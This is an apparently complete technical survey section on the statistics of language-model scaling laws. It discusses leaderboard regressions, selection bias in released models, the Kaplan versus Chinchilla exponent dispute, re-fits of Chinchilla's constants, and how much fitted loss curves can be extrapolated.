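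The ranking of the sources is less certain than it appears in the table. The variance between benchmarks is very imprecise because it is estimated from only six of them. Even if each benchmark's slope were known exactly, the 95% interval for that variance would run from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. This alone would allow R to lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.6. The regression also assumes that a group's level and its slope are unrelated. When Hardy and colleagues dropped this assumption, the variance of slopes between contributors more than doubled and exceeded the variance between benchmarks. They gave this version little weight because the fit was singular, a sign that the data couldn't determine all of its constants.

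### From 0.53 to 0.97

Hardy and colleagues also report a much higher reliability, 0.97, for a slope that they estimate differently. They model the individual answers and assume each one depends on both a general ability, shared across benchmarks, and an ability specific to its benchmark. They then regress these abilities on size, adjusting for deployment type and contributor. The general ability rises steeply with size. Most of the specific abilities hardly change, but the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, rises about half as steeply as the general ability.

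The two numbers measure different kinds of stability, and Hardy and colleagues warn that they are not directly interchangeable. They therefore don't show that the scaling trend becomes almost perfectly stable once the noise is gone. For the raw scores, τ² is the variance of slopes between contexts. For the general ability, one appendix calculates it from how much the slope varies across new samples of test questions with the models kept the same, while another defines it as the spread between contributors. If the first description is right, 0.97 means that the choice of questions changes the slope by only about 18%, but it doesn't show whether Llama and Qwen models have the same slope.

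The way the general ability is defined also gives it an advantage, because differences between benchmarks go into the specific abilities. In the calculation above, averaging over benchmarks raised R to about 0.70 without changing how contributors and architectures were treated. The further rise to 0.97 may come more from the change of definition than from better control of noise. Hardy and colleagues add that statistical models of this type are known to exaggerate the general factor in data on people, and that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models.

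The way the regression on general ability groups models is also a weakness. It has random terms for contributors but none for base models, so it treats two fine-tunes of the same Llama model as unrelated if they come from different contributors. Grouping by organisation missed two-thirds of the documented relationships between models in *LLM DNA*'s test, and grouping by contributor account probably misses many too. The regression on raw scores handles this better because it includes architecture.

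### Six families and one average slope

A smaller analysis in *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models are better at questions that don't depend on local knowledge. The paper collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation, and fitted a regression to open models from six families. The regression predicted the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Each family had its own intercept and its own slope against the logarithm of model size, and each language and each question had its own intercept.

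The average slope was 0.430, with a 95% interval from 0.138 to 0.727. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a model's size multiplies the odds of a correct answer to an English question by 2^0.43, or about 1.35. A model that was right half the time would then be right 57% of the time, with an interval from 52% to 62%. So size helps, but the estimate of how much is imprecise.

Without the family terms, the interval would be narrower because, as Romanou and colleagues explain, the regression would treat correlated observations as independent and overstate its precision. They don't publish a fit without those terms, so we can't tell from their results how much narrower it would be, but a rough calculation suggests it would be much narrower. If about 20 models each answered only 10,000 questions in two languages, a regression that counted every answer as independent would put the slope within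 about 0.004 of its estimate. The reported margin is about 0.29. Nearly all of the difference comes from accounting for the fact that the models belong to only six families, which asking more questions doesn't change.

The slopes for the individual families show why six is too few:

| Family | Models | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | 0.079 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.284 |
| Qwen | 8 | 0.315 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.340 |
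| Mistral | 2 | 0.415 |
| Gemma | 6 | 0.567 |

Gemma's slope is seven times that of Apertus, an open model family from Switzerland. Apertus and Llama each have a model with about 8 billion parameters and one with about 70 billion. On the English versions of the questions that don't depend on local knowledge, the larger Llama scored 13 points higher than the smaller one, but the larger Apertus scored less than 2 points higher. Anything peculiar to one of the two Apertus models, such as a problem late in its training, would affect the Apertus slope as much as size does.

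The regression also ignores the dependence among answers from the same model, because it includes an intercept for each question but not for each model. If a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters is unusually good for its size, thousands of its answers share that advantage, and the regression treats them as separate evidence. The other seven Qwen models dilute the effect on the family's slope, but in a family of two, one unusual model would shift the slope much more. The families aren't entirely uniform either. The Gemma group includes a first-generation model with 7 billion parameters alongside third-generation models. An older model at one end of the size range would tilt the family's slope, as in the two-family example, but this one lies further inside the range, so it probably distorts the slope less.

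### What a family's level stands for

A family's level reflects everything its models have in common, so it doesn't explain why one family is better than another. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such differences using a database of 92 open models, which records each model's size, number of training tokens, design choices and training data composition. Adding design choices and data composition improved predictions of benchmark performance by 3% to 28% relative to using size and tokens alone. Models did best across language and programming tasks when code made up roughly 15% to 25% of their training data.

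The gain confirms that size and data quantity don't capture all the predictable variation in performance. The effects of individual design choices are harder to interpret because nobody assigned those choices at random. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that models with rotary embeddings (a way of encoding the position of each token) did better than models with an older method. But rotary embeddings became common at about the same time as better data and longer training, so part of their apparent benefit may come from those changes. Measuring more features helps separate their effects only when the features vary independently, and developers tend to adopt improvements together.

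Family terms face the same limit when new families are both larger and better trained. These terms remove a lead that is the same at every size, provided each family includes several sizes. Suppose instead that the slope is 10 between family A's two models, at 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and 14 between family B's two models, at 10 billion and 100 billion. Better training may make extra size improve performance more, or returns to size may grow with scale, in which case A would have followed the same curve if its developer had built larger models. Both explanations fit these four models perfectly. Venditti and colleagues could choose between one curve and many lines for mammal brains because they had 1,504 species and the orders overlap in size. Separating the explanations here would require training a large model with A's recipe or a small one with B's.

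Confounding can also occur within a family. Google's report on Gemma 2 (2024) describes three models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, trained on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens respectively. The two smaller models learned by distillation from a larger model, and the largest did not. The extra tokens make the slope against size steeper, while distillation makes it flatter by raising the smaller models' performance. Fitting a separate intercept for Gemma 2 removes neither effect, because both vary within the family. Using training compute as the measure of size would account for the tokens but not for the distillation. Restricting the fit to a single family, or to a single team's training sweep, reduces this problem only if the developer kept the recipe constant.

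### Which models the public gets to see

All these methods take the released models as given, but developers don't release models at random, and this selection can bias the fitted slope. Suppose that developers train nine models, three at each of three sizes. The scores are 20, 30 and 40 at 1 billion parameters, 30, 40 and 50 at 10 billion, and 40, 50 and 60 at 100 billion. The slope is 10 points for every tenfold increase in size. If the developers release only models that score at least 40, they release one small model, two medium ones and all three large ones. A line through these six has a slope of 5, half the true value, because the small model that was released was lucky or unusually well made.

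Selection can also exaggerate the effect of size. A developer has little reason to release a large model that does no better than its smaller one. If all developers withhold such models, performance will improve with size in every released family, including families in which the improvement was due to chance. Family terms do not remove this bias, because the selection acts on differences within families. It can be corrected only with either the rule developers used to decide which models to release or data on the unreleased models.

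Researchers filter the sample further when they choose which models to evaluate. Romanou and colleagues restrict their main results to models in a competitive range of accuracy, but add smaller Qwen and Gemma models back for the regression to provide variation in size. This was sensible, because keeping only the competitive models would have imposed a cut-off like the one in the example.

People prefer to fine-tune good base models, so a successful one may have hundreds of descendants on a leaderboard, while a disappointing one may have very few. In a pooled fit, the successful model then counts hundreds of times. Hardy and colleagues caution that the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard do not represent language models in general, and that the labels for contributor and deployment type are of unknown quality.

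Romanou and colleagues also had to leave all four closed commercial models out of the regression, because their developers don't publish parameter counts. These were the four most accurate models in the study on questions asked in their original languages, and the best of them scored 12.4 points more than the best open model. The fitted slope therefore describes only open models, and a reader can't tell whether the commercial models' lead comes from size, training or both.

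Selecting only the top-ranked models introduces another bias, because a high score is partly luck. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard's entries by estimated general ability, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 entries in the top 1% did. The two rankings measure slightly different things, so luck may not explain every change. But a scaling plot that includes only the best model of each size would select for whatever inflated those scores, most strongly at the sizes with the most entries.

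## What controlled training runs settle and what they leave open

A training sweep avoids most of the problems with released models. All its models are trained with the same recipe, so a larger model can't also be better trained than the rest, and the team keeps the disappointing runs in the data.

A team that trains every model with "the same recipe" still has to decide what that means, including how to count parameters and how to run the first few thousand steps of training. In the best-known dispute about scaling, two teams ran large, careful sweeps but gave developers contradictory advice, mainly because they made such decisions differently.

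### Larger models or more text

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Somewhere in between is the size N* that gives the lowest loss. Both teams described its growth with the budget as a power law:

N* ∝ C^a

The best amount of text then grows as C^(1−a), because D equals C/6N.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent a at 0.73. By that estimate, a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model with about 29 times as many parameters (100^0.73) on only about 3.5 times as much text. As Pearce and Song (2024) recount in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, developers put more of their compute into model size and less into data over the following years. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put a at about 0.50, so that 100 times the compute calls for ten times the parameters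 and ten times the text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of compute.

Chinchilla's success was good evidence that the earlier advice was wrong, but it didn't show why. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had spread this decline over 250,000 steps, so if a model reached its best use of compute early in the run, its learning rate had barely begun to fall by then.

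### Counting the small models

Pearce and Song found a simpler explanation with hardly any training. Kaplan's parameter counts, unlike Hoffmann's, left out the embeddings. In Hoffmann's models the two counts are related approximately by

N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. At N = 1 billion, the embeddings add about 5%. At 10 million they double the total, and at 1 million they make up more than 80% of it. Leaving them out therefore shrinks small models much more than large ones.

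A rough example shows why this makes the line steeper. Two models are each the best size for their compute budgets. One has 10 million parameters, and the other has 100 million and 100 times the compute, so the exponent is 0.5. If 90% of the smaller model's parameters and 10% of the larger one's are left out, the counts become 1 million and 90 million. Compute is proportional to the parameter count, so the budgets are undercounted by the same percentages and appear to be 900 times apart. The exponent becomes log 90/log 900, or about 0.66.

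To see whether the effect was large enough, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's loss formula to calculate training curves for 20 hypothetical models in the same size range as Kaplan's. Leaving out the embeddings raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.74 with the formula's original constants, and from 0.51 to 0.78 with constants from a later re-fit. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

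The algebra also shows that the best model size, counted without embeddings, doesn't follow a power law. Kaplan's 0.73 is the slope of a short stretch of a curve, and it would have been lower if the training runs had included much larger models.

The effect of a parameter-counting error depends on its form. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann's analysis and found that its main results withstood sizeable errors. Additive and systematic errors affected the results most. This makes sense because, on logarithmic axes, miscounting every model by the same percentage moves all the points equally and does not change the slope. Omitting the embeddings removes a different percentage from each model, so it can change the slope.

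### Warm-up, batch size and the rest of the gap

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, settled more of the question with over 900 training runs. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text. For each compute budget, they trained several sizes and found the one with the lowest loss, then fitted a line through these best sizes. They began by imitating Kaplan's set-up, then corrected it step by step.

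| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb text | Exponent, OpenWebText2 text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Last layer's operations counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warm-up also shortened for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decline also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Constant learning rate, but optimiser tuned for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The first row is well above 0.73 because it matches Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their batches (the amount of text a model processes before each update) were too large for small models, and they estimated 0.73 after allowing for this.

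The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's compute count omitted these operations as well as the embeddings. In Porian's models, this leaves out about 10% of the compute at the largest sizes and 90% at the smallest.

The warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. For small budgets, that was about as much text as the best model should have been trained on in total, or more. Small models had to be trained on extra text to finish the warm-up, so small budgets seemed to call for smaller models and more text than they really did. Larger budgets weren't affected, so the recommended model size appeared to grow too fast with budget. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warm-up tokens as it has parameters.

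The last correction was to the optimiser, the program that updates the parameters. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size and adjusted how long the optimiser averages over earlier steps.

The tuned runs have no learning-rate decline, so they should be compared with the third row. On RefinedWeb, counting the last layer then accounts for 38% of the total drop in the exponent, the shorter warm-up for 31% and the tuned optimiser for 31%. On OpenWebText2 the shares are 48%, 28% and 25%. These shares can depend on the order of the corrections, but at least for the optimiser the order made little difference. Tuning it without the other two corrections lowered the RefinedWeb exponent by 0.118, and tuning it after them lowered the exponent by 0.105.

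Controlled training runs gave little support to Hoffmann's own explanation, the learning-rate schedule. Matching the decline in the learning rate to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the tuned runs reached 0.50 with no decline. In Pearce and Song's small experiment, changing from Kaplan's schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, instead of lowering it.

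Both teams agree that counting was the largest single cause, but they still differ on how much it explains. Pearce and Song can get from 0.50 to the published 0.73 with counting alone, while Porian and colleagues also need the warm-up. They probably differ partly because they used different ranges of model sizes. Pearce and Song simulated models with fewer than 1,000 parameters, nearly all of them embeddings, while Porian's smallest model had 5 million parameters.

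None of this was visible in the quality of the fit. Porian's imitation of Kaplan's set-up on RefinedWeb had an R² of 0.999 and a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.85, while the tuned version had an R² of 0.997 and an interval of 0.49 to 0.50. The intervals are narrow because they allow only for random error, not for systematic errors such as a warm-up that is too long for every small model.

A plot of loss against compute wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Poor settings made the small models' loss too high, and the missing operations made their compute look too low. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the curves from the first and last rows of the table almost coincide. A developer could have used Kaplan's curve to forecast the loss quite well and still trained a model of the wrong size.

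Porian's tuned fit supports an exponent of 0.50. Extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, about 23,000 times the largest budget in the fit, it recommends a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size. That agreement is impressive over such a long extrapolation, but Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen Chinchilla's size from their own fitted curves. The result therefore shows that two sweeps agree, though neither directly observed the best size at that budget.

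### One suite of models, many exponents

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, tested how much such results depend on the choice of models. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. The ratio of width to depth varied across these models, whereas most sweeps keep it nearly constant. The team trained each model on 350 billion tokens and saved a copy, or checkpoint, every 2 billion. With some shorter runs at other learning rates, this produced more than 4,000 checkpoints.

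The team estimated the exponent a in two ways. In one, they drew a line through the models with the lowest loss for their compute. In the other, they fitted Hoffmann's loss formula to all the checkpoints and calculated a from its constants.

| Checkpoints in the fit | a, from the best models | a, from the loss formula |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
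| Over 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Runs with half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero before each measurement | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the same checkpoints give an exponent of 0.46 or 0.70, depending on the method. With 100 times the compute, the first exponent implies about 8 times the parameters and the second about 25 times. This gap is as wide as the one between Kaplan and Hoffmann, even though the data, design and counting are the same.

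The figure of 0.80 is easier to explain. With at least 120 billion tokens and at most 2 billion parameters, every model in that row was trained on at least 60 tokens per parameter, three times Chinchilla's 20, so none is near the best balance for its budget. The amount of text also varies by less than a factor of three, so almost any large increase in compute has to come from parameters, which pushes the exponent towards 1. The last two rows cover only about the first 100 billion tokens, and the second row is a fair comparison for them. Compared with that row, halving the learning rate hardly matters, but lowering it to zero before each measurement still raises the first estimate by 0.10.

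McLeish and colleagues also picked five of their models that resembled five of Hoffmann's in size and shape, and matched the amounts of text. With the loss formula, their exponent fell from 0.70 to 0.63, and Hoffmann's rose from 0.51 to 0.61. They rightly present this as a warning that small changes in selection can alter the result. The gap between the exponents shrank from 0.18 to 0.02, which also suggests that the two sweeps disagree largely because they sampled different models.

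The best model size is hard to locate because the loss changes little around it. Under Hoffmann's formula, a model with Chinchilla's compute budget but twice the parameters and half the training text would have a loss less than 1% higher. Differences in loss too small to matter to a developer can therefore change the estimated exponent substantially.

Even a sweep can confound model size with the amount of training text if the team always increases both together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted curves to runs that all had one ratio of tokens to parameters and then predicted runs with other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. *Skaling* (2026) compared fits to a full grid of model sizes and token counts with fits to an L-shaped part of the grid. With Hoffmann's formula, the error on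 the most distant test runs was four times as large when the fit used only the L-shaped part.

A model's shape also matters. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that it has little effect, because a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But with their exponent of about −0.05 for loss against compute, cutting loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute (0.97^(−20)). In the Gemstones suite, deeper models had a lower loss and better benchmark scores for the same number of operations, while wider models reached a given loss in fewer hours on the team's hardware. The better shape therefore depends on whether training is measured in operations or time.

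### Checkpoints and seeds

Four thousand checkpoints from 22 models are closely related samples. Neighbouring checkpoints have almost the same parameter values, and if a run goes unusually well, the advantage can last through all 175 of its checkpoints. All the checkpoints in a run also have the same model size, N. A run therefore provides little more than one observation of the effect of size, however many checkpoints it has. The number of training tokens changes within a run, so the checkpoints provide much more information about the effect of data.

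Some of the random variation between runs comes from the seed, the number that fixes a model's random starting parameters and often the order of the text. The shift of up to 3.5% between repeated runs can substantially change an estimate of an exponent as small as 0.05. If chance raises one model's loss by 3.5% and lowers the loss of a model with 100 times the compute by 3.5%, a line through the two gives an exponent of 0.065, or 0.035 if the shifts are reversed.

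Training every model several times reduces random error. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a sweep on insurance data, trains each model five times and averages the predictions, which cuts random error by a factor of about 2.2 if the runs are independent. Choshen and colleagues consider repetition wasteful for language models and prefer to train more models of different sizes, each with its own seed. This is good advice for estimating a slope, because each run then adds a new size as well as a new seed. But without repeated runs, a researcher can't easily tell whether a model's unusual result is due to chance or to a real bend in the curve. Choshen and colleagues met this problem with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which made predictions for larger models worse. Cross-validation, which leaves out part of the data and predicts it from the rest, failed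 to identify such models.

New seeds don't remove errors that all the runs share. If every model reads the same text in the same order, an unusual passage can shift all their losses at the same step. Shared training settings are a worse problem because their effect can change with model size. Repeating Kaplan's runs with a hundred new seeds and the same warm-up would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong exponent.

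Checkpoints are still worth using. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 curves to their collection, which covers over 40 model families. Fits that included losses from throughout training predicted the loss of the largest model in a family considerably better than fits to final losses alone. Researchers had often avoided checkpoints because the learning rate is still high mid-run, so an unfinished model isn't equivalent to one whose training was planned to end there. For predicting loss, the extra information evidently outweighs this mismatch, except at the start of training. Excluding losses from the first 10 billion tokens cut the error for some families, including OPT and Pythia, from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

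This is consistent with the Gemstones result, in which lowering the learning rate before each measurement changed an exponent by 0.10. A checkpoint can be close enough to a finished model to forecast its loss but still lead to the wrong estimate of the best size, which depends on much smaller differences.

Choshen and colleagues recommend fitting the curve to at least five models, which can be small. A developer with enough compute can also train the large model itself for about 30% of its run and extend the curve from there. To check that fitting was useful, they tested the assumption that the large model would do no better than the best small one. The average error was 18%, compared with 4% for the best fits.

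### The effect of scale under one training method

Kaplan's sweep correctly measured what happens when a team enlarges its models but keeps the same warm-up and batch size. Developers, however, wanted to know what happens when each model gets settings that suit it. That requires changing the settings along with the size, as Porian and colleagues did, and the result then depends on how well the team tunes them. A "fixed" warm-up can also mean the same number of steps, the same share of the run or a length proportional to the model's size.

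Readers can check for such problems only if researchers report their settings. *(Mis)Fitting* found that most of the papers it surveyed leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

A sweep therefore identifies the effect of scale under one training method, and further runs are needed to learn how far that effect carries over. The evidence that it carries over to different text is fairly encouraging. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings only on RefinedWeb, yet got nearly the same exponent on OpenWebText2 (0.518) as on RefinedWeb (0.497). The Gemstones models with at least 500 million parameters kept the same ranking on four collections of web text, although that test changed the text used to measure loss and not the training text.

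According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek got a conflicting exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the high quality of that text. Porian and colleagues suspect instead that DeepSeek's models trained on the same text more than once, because the collection has only about 30 billion tokens. A sweep with a larger collection of similar quality could distinguish the two explanations.

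Changing the design is riskier. Porian and colleagues cite a study of multilayer perceptrons, a much simpler kind of network, in which the best size grew with an exponent of only 0.35. Among language models, the model-size constants A and α that Choshen and colleagues borrowed worked for most families but not for T5-Pile, which has separate stacks of layers for input and output. Extrapolating over a shorter distance also reduced their error for the largest OPT model, from 37% to 25% when they started from 13 billion parameters and to 15% when they started from 30 billion.

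Borrowing constants from another family works, even though the constants differ a lot between families, because A and α rise and fall together. In a family with a larger α, the size penalty shrinks faster as models grow, but the larger A means that it starts higher, so the two families' curves can nearly coincide over the sizes that developers train. Outside that range, the curves separate and borrowed constants become much less reliable. Some of the apparent differences in the constants may also be estimation error, because a few models of similar size determine the height of the curve much better than they determine A and α separately.

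## How far a fitted curve can be extrapolated

Developers fit curves to cheap training runs to forecast the results of expensive ones, so the curves have to stay accurate far outside the range of their data. These forecasts depend heavily on E, the irreducible loss. E is hard to estimate from small models because their loss is still far above it, but it makes up most of the loss of a large model.

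Suppose that loss falls with training compute as

L = E + K·C^(−α)

where K is a constant. When compute rises by 1%, the excess loss, L − E, falls by about α percent. But the excess is only a fraction 1 − E/L of the total, so the total falls by less. On logarithmic axes, the slope at any point is

slope = −α(1 − E/L)

With α = 0.30 and E = 1.7, the slope is −0.15 at a loss of 3.4 and only −0.045 at a loss of 2.0. A straight line can therefore fit a short stretch of the curve closely but predict poorly beyond it. The tangent at a loss of 3.4 predicts a loss of 1.70 for 100 times the compute, whereas the curve gives 2.13. For 1,000 times the compute, the tangent predicts 1.21, which is below the irreducible loss of 1.7.

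Adding E to the formula removes this error, but the researcher then has to estimate E, usually without any run whose loss is close to it. Suppose the curve above is the true one. A developer has one run with a loss of 2.000 and a second run that used 100 times the compute and reached a loss of 1.775. Each row of the table extends the curve from the second run, using a different assumed E and the exponent that fits both runs exactly for that E.

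| Assumed E | Exponent α | Forecast for another 100 times the compute | Further compute needed for a loss of 1.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.68 | 8 times |
| 1.70 (true) | 0.30 | 1.72 | 83 times |
| 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.75 | Impossible |

An error of 0.1 in E, about 6%, cuts the exponent from 0.30 to 0.18. The three forecasts of loss are within 5% of each other, but the amounts of compute they imply are very different. A third run halfway between the first two would do little to distinguish the curves, because they predict losses of 1.86, 1.85 and 1.83 there, and a new random seed can shift a loss by more than the gaps between them.

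Forecasts from a fitted curve become less certain the further it is extrapolated. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, and that estimating the floor, E, adds more uncertainty. For example, if the exponent has a standard error of 0.02, the forecast excess loss is uncertain by about 12% at 300 times the compute (300^0.02 = 1.12) and by about 26% at 90,000 times, even when E is known exactly.

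### Chinchilla's constants, estimated again

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You checked Hoffmann's constants, including E, by recovering the data from one of the original figures. Each model appears in the figure as a dot, with its position showing size and training compute and its colour showing loss. They saved the figure in a format that stores the exact coordinates and colour of every dot, then matched the colours to the printed scale. The scale has 256 shades, so each loss is accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, left out five with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the rest.

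| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

For Chinchilla, the two sets of constants give losses of 1.92 and 1.97, less than 3% apart, but the gap grows for larger models. With 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and 100 times its training text, which takes 10,000 times the compute, the original constants give a loss of 1.75 and the revised ones 1.85. A loss of 1.75 is more than two standard errors below the revised E, so if the re-fit is right, probably no amount of compute would reach it.

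Part of the original problem was that the main text of Hoffmann's paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The larger problem was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the fitting program met its stopping rule before it had found the best constants.

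The early stop also explains the paper's implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues measured uncertainty with the bootstrap: they drew a new dataset of the same size from the original runs, allowing repeats, refitted the curve, and repeated this many times to see how much the constants varied. Because the program stopped almost where it started, the constants hardly varied, and the paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the published precision would have required about 600,000 runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

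A second team repeated the exercise with a more precise extraction method. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports an interval about 0.045 wide, centred on an exponent of about 0.50. The team also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap fit from the finished curve instead of from scratch. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed the early stop, so it is the better explanation for their narrow interval. But starting from the finished curve is a common shortcut and could narrow the intervals in other papers.

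At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants give an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used and the results of their other two methods. The contradiction arose because the fitting program stopped too early. With the revised constants, obtained by running the program to the end, the same formula gives an optimum of about 20.

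### Different curves that fit equally well

Even when a fitting program runs to the end, it returns only one curve, and others may fit the data almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the forecasts from such curves can differ.

Each curve's score is its fitting loss, which is the Huber loss that Hoffmann and colleagues used, averaged over all runs. This loss is quadratic for errors up to about 0.1% and linear for larger ones. Running the standard program from even a few thousand starting guesses can't establish whether a curve with a lower loss exists.

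Mlodozeniec and Frei replaced this with branch and bound, a search that rules out whole regions of constants at once. They first rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every run. The search then works on boxes, each defined by a lower and an upper limit for every constant. Setting all the constants to their lower limits gives the lowest prediction in the box for each run, and setting them to their upper limits gives the highest. If these are 2.6 and 2.8 for a run whose measured loss was 2.5, every curve in the box misses that run by at least 4%. Combining these minimum misses over all runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss of every curve in the box. If the program has already found a curve with a fitting loss below that bound, it discards the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and tests each half. It stops when the fitting loss of the best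 curve so far is provably within a chosen margin of the minimum.

The same bounds make it possible to find the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. When many different models fit about equally well, statisticians call it the Rashomon effect.

The 75-fold disagreement at the start of the report, over the compute needed for a given loss, is between two curves fitted to ten artificial runs with budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 operations and 2% noise. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the runs from two power laws joined end to end, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33, and designed the join so that several curves of the form E + K·C^(−α) would fit well. The fitting losses of the two curves differ by less than 0.12%, so improving the fitting program could not show which is right.

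Across all the curves within 1% of the minimum, the forecast loss at 300 times the largest run ranges from 0.120 to 0.239. The formula used to generate the artificial data gives about 0.045, which is below the whole range. The true curve becomes less steep but has no floor. A formula with one exponent can imitate that change in slope only by adding a floor, which makes every forecast too high. The range of near-best curves reflects the uncertainty in fitting one formula, but not the error from choosing the wrong formula.

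Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four published sets of training runs: Chinchilla's, one from Meta's Llama 3, one from Apple and one called Delphi, each with between 81 and 149 runs. They fitted Hoffmann's five-constant formula to each set in the standard way. They then searched for other curves with an equal or lower fitting loss whose forecasts at 300 times the largest run were as high or as low as possible. The extreme curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

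These factors mix real ambiguity with poor optimisation. Branch and bound showed that the standard fits were between 2% and 180% above the minimum fitting loss, and when a fit is poor, it is easier for other curves to match it. As a rough guide, with 100 independent runs, a curve 2% above the minimum is hard to tell from the best one, so a spread among such curves is real ambiguity. A curve 180% above the minimum is clearly worse, and a better program would rule it out. More starting guesses usually lowered the fitting loss and narrowed the spread, but not always. For Llama 3, a grid of 32 guesses found a better curve than a grid of 3,125.

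Mlodozeniec and Frei couldn't certify the range for five constants at such small margins, because the search would have taken too much computation. It is therefore unknown how much of the 14-fold or 146-fold spread would remain with perfect optimisation. Treating each measured loss as exact, as they do, also understates the real uncertainty, because most runs used a single seed.

Improving the optimisation takes little compute, but resolving real ambiguity requires more informative runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei mention a method by Li and colleagues (2026) that chooses each new run by how much it should narrow the forecast at the target size, relative to its cost. In the two-run example above, this method would favour a run beyond the second over one between the two, because the three candidate curves diverge beyond the second run.

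### Simpler and more flexible formulas

A power law with no floor has only two constants. In *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012), Stumpf and Porter proposed that, as a rule of thumb, data claimed to follow a power law should lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over at least a factor of 100 in both quantities. They also wanted statistical support and a plausible mechanism. Metabolic rate easily spans that range, since an elephant uses thousands of times as much energy as a mouse. A language model's loss cannot, because it can only fall from about 10.8, the loss from uniform guessing, to a floor near 1.7, which is a factor of about 6.

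A power law can hold even if the measured losses don't span a hundredfold range. With an exponent of −0.05, reducing the loss a hundredfold would take 10^40 times the compute, which is beyond any experiment. But a straight line through the measured losses on log-log axes is weak evidence for a power law, since many other curves look straight over so small a range. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also cautions that a scaling law may summarise results without fully explaining what causes them.

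Adding a floor brings the number of constants to three. A broken power law also allows the slope to change. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f)

Leaving aside the floor a, the slope on logarithmic axes starts at −c₀ and changes by c₁ around the point where x^(c₁) equals d. The sign of f determines whether the curve becomes steeper or flatter, and its size determines how gradual the change is. This form has six constants, and each further break adds three. A power law with a floor is the special case in which the slope flattens to zero, so the two are hard to tell apart until the curve has finished bending.

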